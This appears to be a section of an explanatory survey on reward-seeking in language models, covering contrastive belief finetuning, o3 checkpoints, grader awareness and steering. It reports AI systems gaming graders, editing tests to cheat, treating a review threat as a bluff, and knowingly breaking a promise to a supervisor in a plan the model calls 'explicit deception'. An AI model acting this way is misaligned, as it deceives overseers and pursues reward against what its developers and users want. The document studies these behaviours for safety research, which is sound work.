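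Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. The researchers checked flagged transcripts by hand and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. These figures count only written metagaming that a monitor flagged, so the true rates may be higher. They also come from different models, so they don't show how much o3 changed after release.

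### An odd number or an even one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test from the same work. The user asks for an even number, but metadata in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward. The *gaming rate* is the proportion of answers that follow the metadata. The late checkpoint had a higher gaming rate than both the early checkpoint and the released o3 under several wordings of the instructions.

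To test whether the model followed any conspicuous hint, the researchers changed the name of the metadata field. The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the number meant. The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

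The model still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to, or when threatened with human review of its reasoning. In some transcripts, it decided that the threat was a bluff because the dataset was probably too large for anyone to check.

This resembles case (a) in the gridworld, where the rule favours rocks and the users want diamonds. A model with the intention objective should give the user an even number. But a prompt that displays its reward rule is strange, and a model might take the hint as a clue to what the testers want. One of the researchers reports that the late checkpoint often persuaded itself to take misaligned actions by reasoning that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A model that believed this could follow the hint to please its developers.

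Prompts can also make a model that follows the grader appear to side with the user. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between the grader and the user in a prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised it as a test and wrote its code the way the user liked. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed by training it, and left the prompt alone. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a model continues its training on invented documents that treat some false claim as a fact. Their method, which they call contrastive, works as follows:

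1. Choose a feature of computer code with two options, neither of which is better. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
2. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and the developer.
3. Generate about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference, in the form of news articles, memos, papers and so on. In one, a screencast script claims that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a transcript of a company meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the importance of double quotation marks.
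4. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and the developer wants loops. Train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities want, not how AI systems behave, because a model might simply imitate any behaviour they described. The researchers used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an imaginary European Union law, which they expected to influence the model least. They used three features of code: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors quietly or stops at once.

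If the model follows the grader, its style should change when its belief about the grader changes. This test is like the one in Smith's argument about moral motivation.

The experiment needs two authorities because of a problem the researchers call *belief transfer*. At first they gave models documents about only one authority. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. It started writing comprehensions, but its reasoning showed that it assumed the leadership would want to comply with EU law. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. A model that serves users might likewise write comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, on the reasonable assumption that users like them too.

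When the grader and the developer prefer opposite styles, these motives predict opposite results. Suppose a model uses the style preferred by the authority it follows 90% of the time. If it follows the grader, the copy taught that the grader wants comprehensions uses them 90% of the time and the copy taught the reverse uses them 10% of the time, a gap of +80 points. If it follows the developer, the gap is −80 points. If the documents affect the model merely by mentioning comprehensions, both copies change by the same amount and the gap is zero.

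### Measuring the gap

A difference in percentage points can be misleading when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds. For a feature f, let R be the proportion of answers that have it. The log-odds of R are

logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)),

and the gap is

Δ_f = logit R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f).

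A positive gap means the model follows the grader. A rise from 48% to 52% and a rise from 1% to 5% are both four points, but the first adds 0.16 to the log-odds and the second adds 1.65, because the odds in the second case rise more than fivefold. Log-odds are undefined if a feature appears in every answer or in none, so the researchers estimate R as (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k answers out of n have the feature.

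### A promise to a supervisor

The most striking result concerns honesty rather than coding style. In a test called Broken Promises, the model needs a tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break it and finish.

One copy of each checkpoint learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the proportion of runs, out of about 300 each, in which the model broke its promise.

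| o3 checkpoint, before safety training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a difference of about 4.2. The early checkpoint's are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of about 0.75. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one.

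The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so it already behaved roughly as if the grader rewarded completion. The result therefore doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The large change was in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promises even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty is as much evidence of following the grader as the other copy's dishonesty.

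For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about promises made honesty generally more prominent, which is a good reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. A version of Log Falsification showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

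In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats broken commitments as unacceptable, then reasoned that the grader would run tests and that failing them would count against it. It called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

### Coding style over the course of training

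The results on coding style are less dramatic but broader. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from the o3 run and trained 36 models from each, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They ran the models on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of the sets involve an ethical choice, such as whether to disable a monitor, but they counted only the style of the code.

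Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that it had grown rounded to 1.000 in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have widened too if later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents.

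The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in Broken Promises, but results were mixed on tasks with a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or may just be less likely to recall the documents.

One objection since publication is that a strict company policy on quotation marks is hard to take seriously, so the model was bound to follow the grader over the leadership. This could explain the grader's advantage at a given checkpoint, but not why that advantage grows across checkpoints, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents and a demand for honesty is a believable policy.

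### Models with known targets

Nobody knows what o3 was aiming at, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

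On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided with the grader slightly more than with users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and when asked directly, this version named users as its target only 82% of the time, while the other versions named their own targets 94% and 99% of the time. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the method has had only limited testing on a model that really serves users, the kind developers would most like to recognise.

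The documents also weakened the dispositions they were supposed to reveal. Before reading them, the three versions acted for their chosen authority in 67–72% of a separate set of scenarios. Afterwards they did so in 37–46%, still about three times the rate for either of the other authorities. The measured gaps may therefore be smaller than they would have been if the documents had changed only the models' beliefs.

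A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three other authorities, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference is consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster than Kimi K2.5 and talked about reward more openly.

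The documents never mentioned editing tests, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the cheating models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a few tricks. This goes further than Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to cheat and found that the models sought reward less on unfamiliar tasks. The findings are compatible because writing a short Python function is very close to what the cheating models did in training. Graders could strongly influence a model's behavior on that kind of task but have little influence in a maze.

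### What could go wrong with the method

Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked. So if it produces no gap in a new model, the model may not be seeking reward, or the documents may not have worked. They also studied only one training run, mostly on short tasks, and tested only a few authorities. Something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, might influence a model more.

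Memory also complicates the results, since a model can follow the grader partly because it has forgotten the alternative. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. The researchers examined recall, longer reasoning and several other explanations for the trend in o3, and found none of them adequate.

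Run-to-run variation seems far too small to explain a 78-point gap. Five repeats of one experiment, using an earlier recipe, produced final rates within four points of each other, although any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

### Grader awareness inside the network

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' internal activity. A monitor found signs of them in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. *41 days*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic called the model's growing tendency to reason about evaluation "concerning".

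The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the models' abilities and risks, contains a more detailed study. The researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short English descriptions, and applied it to 50 randomly chosen points in each transcript. Another model then sorted the descriptions into *nominal* awareness, where the model being studied only registers that a grader exists, and *exploitative* awareness, where it considers how to satisfy a grader.

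Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's written text. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in programming environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of grader hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the model that grades it. Both kinds became more common as training went on.

The translation tool's output is sometimes made up, so the researchers checked it with probes. They recorded the network's activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and on longer versions that added, for instance, that a language model would grade the style. The difference between the recordings gives a direction in the network's activity that represents being graded. Activity lay further along this direction in the high-risk environments, and further still in transcripts that the tool had flagged.

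They then suppressed this direction by *steering*, which means adjusting the network's activity while it runs. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, so awareness of the grader was helping to cause habits that graders rewarded. But the effects were mainly on presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

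Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Something in the prompts besides grader awareness must therefore also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic did this work on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one it released.

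The contrastive method changes what the model thinks the grader wants and makes it conflict with what someone else wants. Steering instead suppresses the thought of a grader, so the steering results don't show whom the model would obey in such a conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, regard Anthropic's findings as consistent with the trend in o3 but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

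Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, during training, the model wrote about being graded more often in programming environments than in alignment environments. On matched programming tasks, it did so about as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5. This fits the view that reward-seeking depends on the setting and is most likely where a model has had the most practice with graders.

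### Which objectives fit

The promise experiment is a version of case (a), carried out on beliefs. The grader favours one thing and the developers want another, and the two copies of the model disagree about which is which. Suppose that the outcome objective here is a finished program. The objectives then predict the following:

| Objective | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
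|---|---|---|
| Outcome (a finished program) | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| Rule | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Signal | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Intention | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |

The late checkpoint's 87% and 9% match the rule and signal objectives and exclude the other two as its main motive in this test. They also don't fit a model that valued honesty for its own sake, which would have kept its promise in both columns. The early checkpoint's 40% and 24% are much harder to interpret. They could come from a weak concern with the grader mixed with other motives.

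A version of belief transfer might explain even this case. The leadership employs the people who build the grader, and a model could reason that a company really wants what it rewards, whatever its executives announce. Such a model would have the intention objective and a cynical belief about its developers. The documents contradict this belief, and the transcript in which the model calls its own plan deception suggests that it wasn't reasoning this way, but one transcript isn't conclusive.

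The experiment can't distinguish the rule objective from the signal objective, because the late checkpoint had no switch like the one in case (b). Tampering experiments do offer models a switch, but they have mostly used other models and haven't controlled what those models believed about their graders.

For the same reason, the results don't satisfy Turner's prediction about reward optimisers, which requires a model to interfere with the reward signal. They do fit his later view that language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen the thought of it. Højmark and colleagues are more worried. They think predicting the grader is useful in almost any training environment, so they expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also think a model that pleases its grader when it knows its developers would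 object shouldn't count as aligned, whatever its reasons. They can be right even if the results don't satisfy Turner's prediction, since a model may follow the grader's rule closely without ever wanting to interfere with the reward signal.

### Terminal or instrumental

The late checkpoint would break its promise whether it wanted high grades for their own sake or to protect some other aim. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The researcher says that many colleagues dismissed the model as merely wanting reward in the current episode, which they found less alarming than a hidden long-term aim.

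A commenter argued that the toy environment does provide some evidence. A schemer, meaning a model that behaves well to protect a hidden aim, would be foolish to give an odd number when the user had asked for an even one, because it would reveal that something was wrong with it and gain almost nothing. The researcher replied that this model had been through only capability training, which had never penalised it for looking bad. The model might also have correctly predicted that nobody would carry out an expensive retraining over such a small offence. And a model that had pursued reward successfully for long enough might do so out of habit, without thinking about the aim that originally made reward useful.

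The researcher doubts that this model had a coherent long-term plan, because it couldn't do very long tasks. Tests that tempt a model to reveal its motives also didn't work well on it, because any mention of reward set off layers of reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motives equally seriously, and that these carry different risks. Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* separates an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score from one that wants training to reinforce its behaviour. Developers could satisfy the first very easily by giving it the score, without changing the deployed model, whereas the second wants its weights to change.

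Contrastive beliefs could in principle separate some of these motives too. Researchers could teach both copies that the grader likes comprehensions, and teach only one of them that grades no longer affect training or deployment. Both copies would keep writing comprehensions if the model wanted grades for their own sake, but the copy that thought grades had no effect would stop if the model wanted them as protection. Researchers could also teach one copy that a certain command sets its recorded score to the maximum, and see whether it uses the command, to separate the rule objective from the signal objective. Such beliefs are more complicated than a preference for quotation marks, and models already fail to recall the simpler ones in some tasks. The paper also predicts that invented documents may stop working on future models, which may be better at noticing that a new belief doesn't fit with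 everything else they know.
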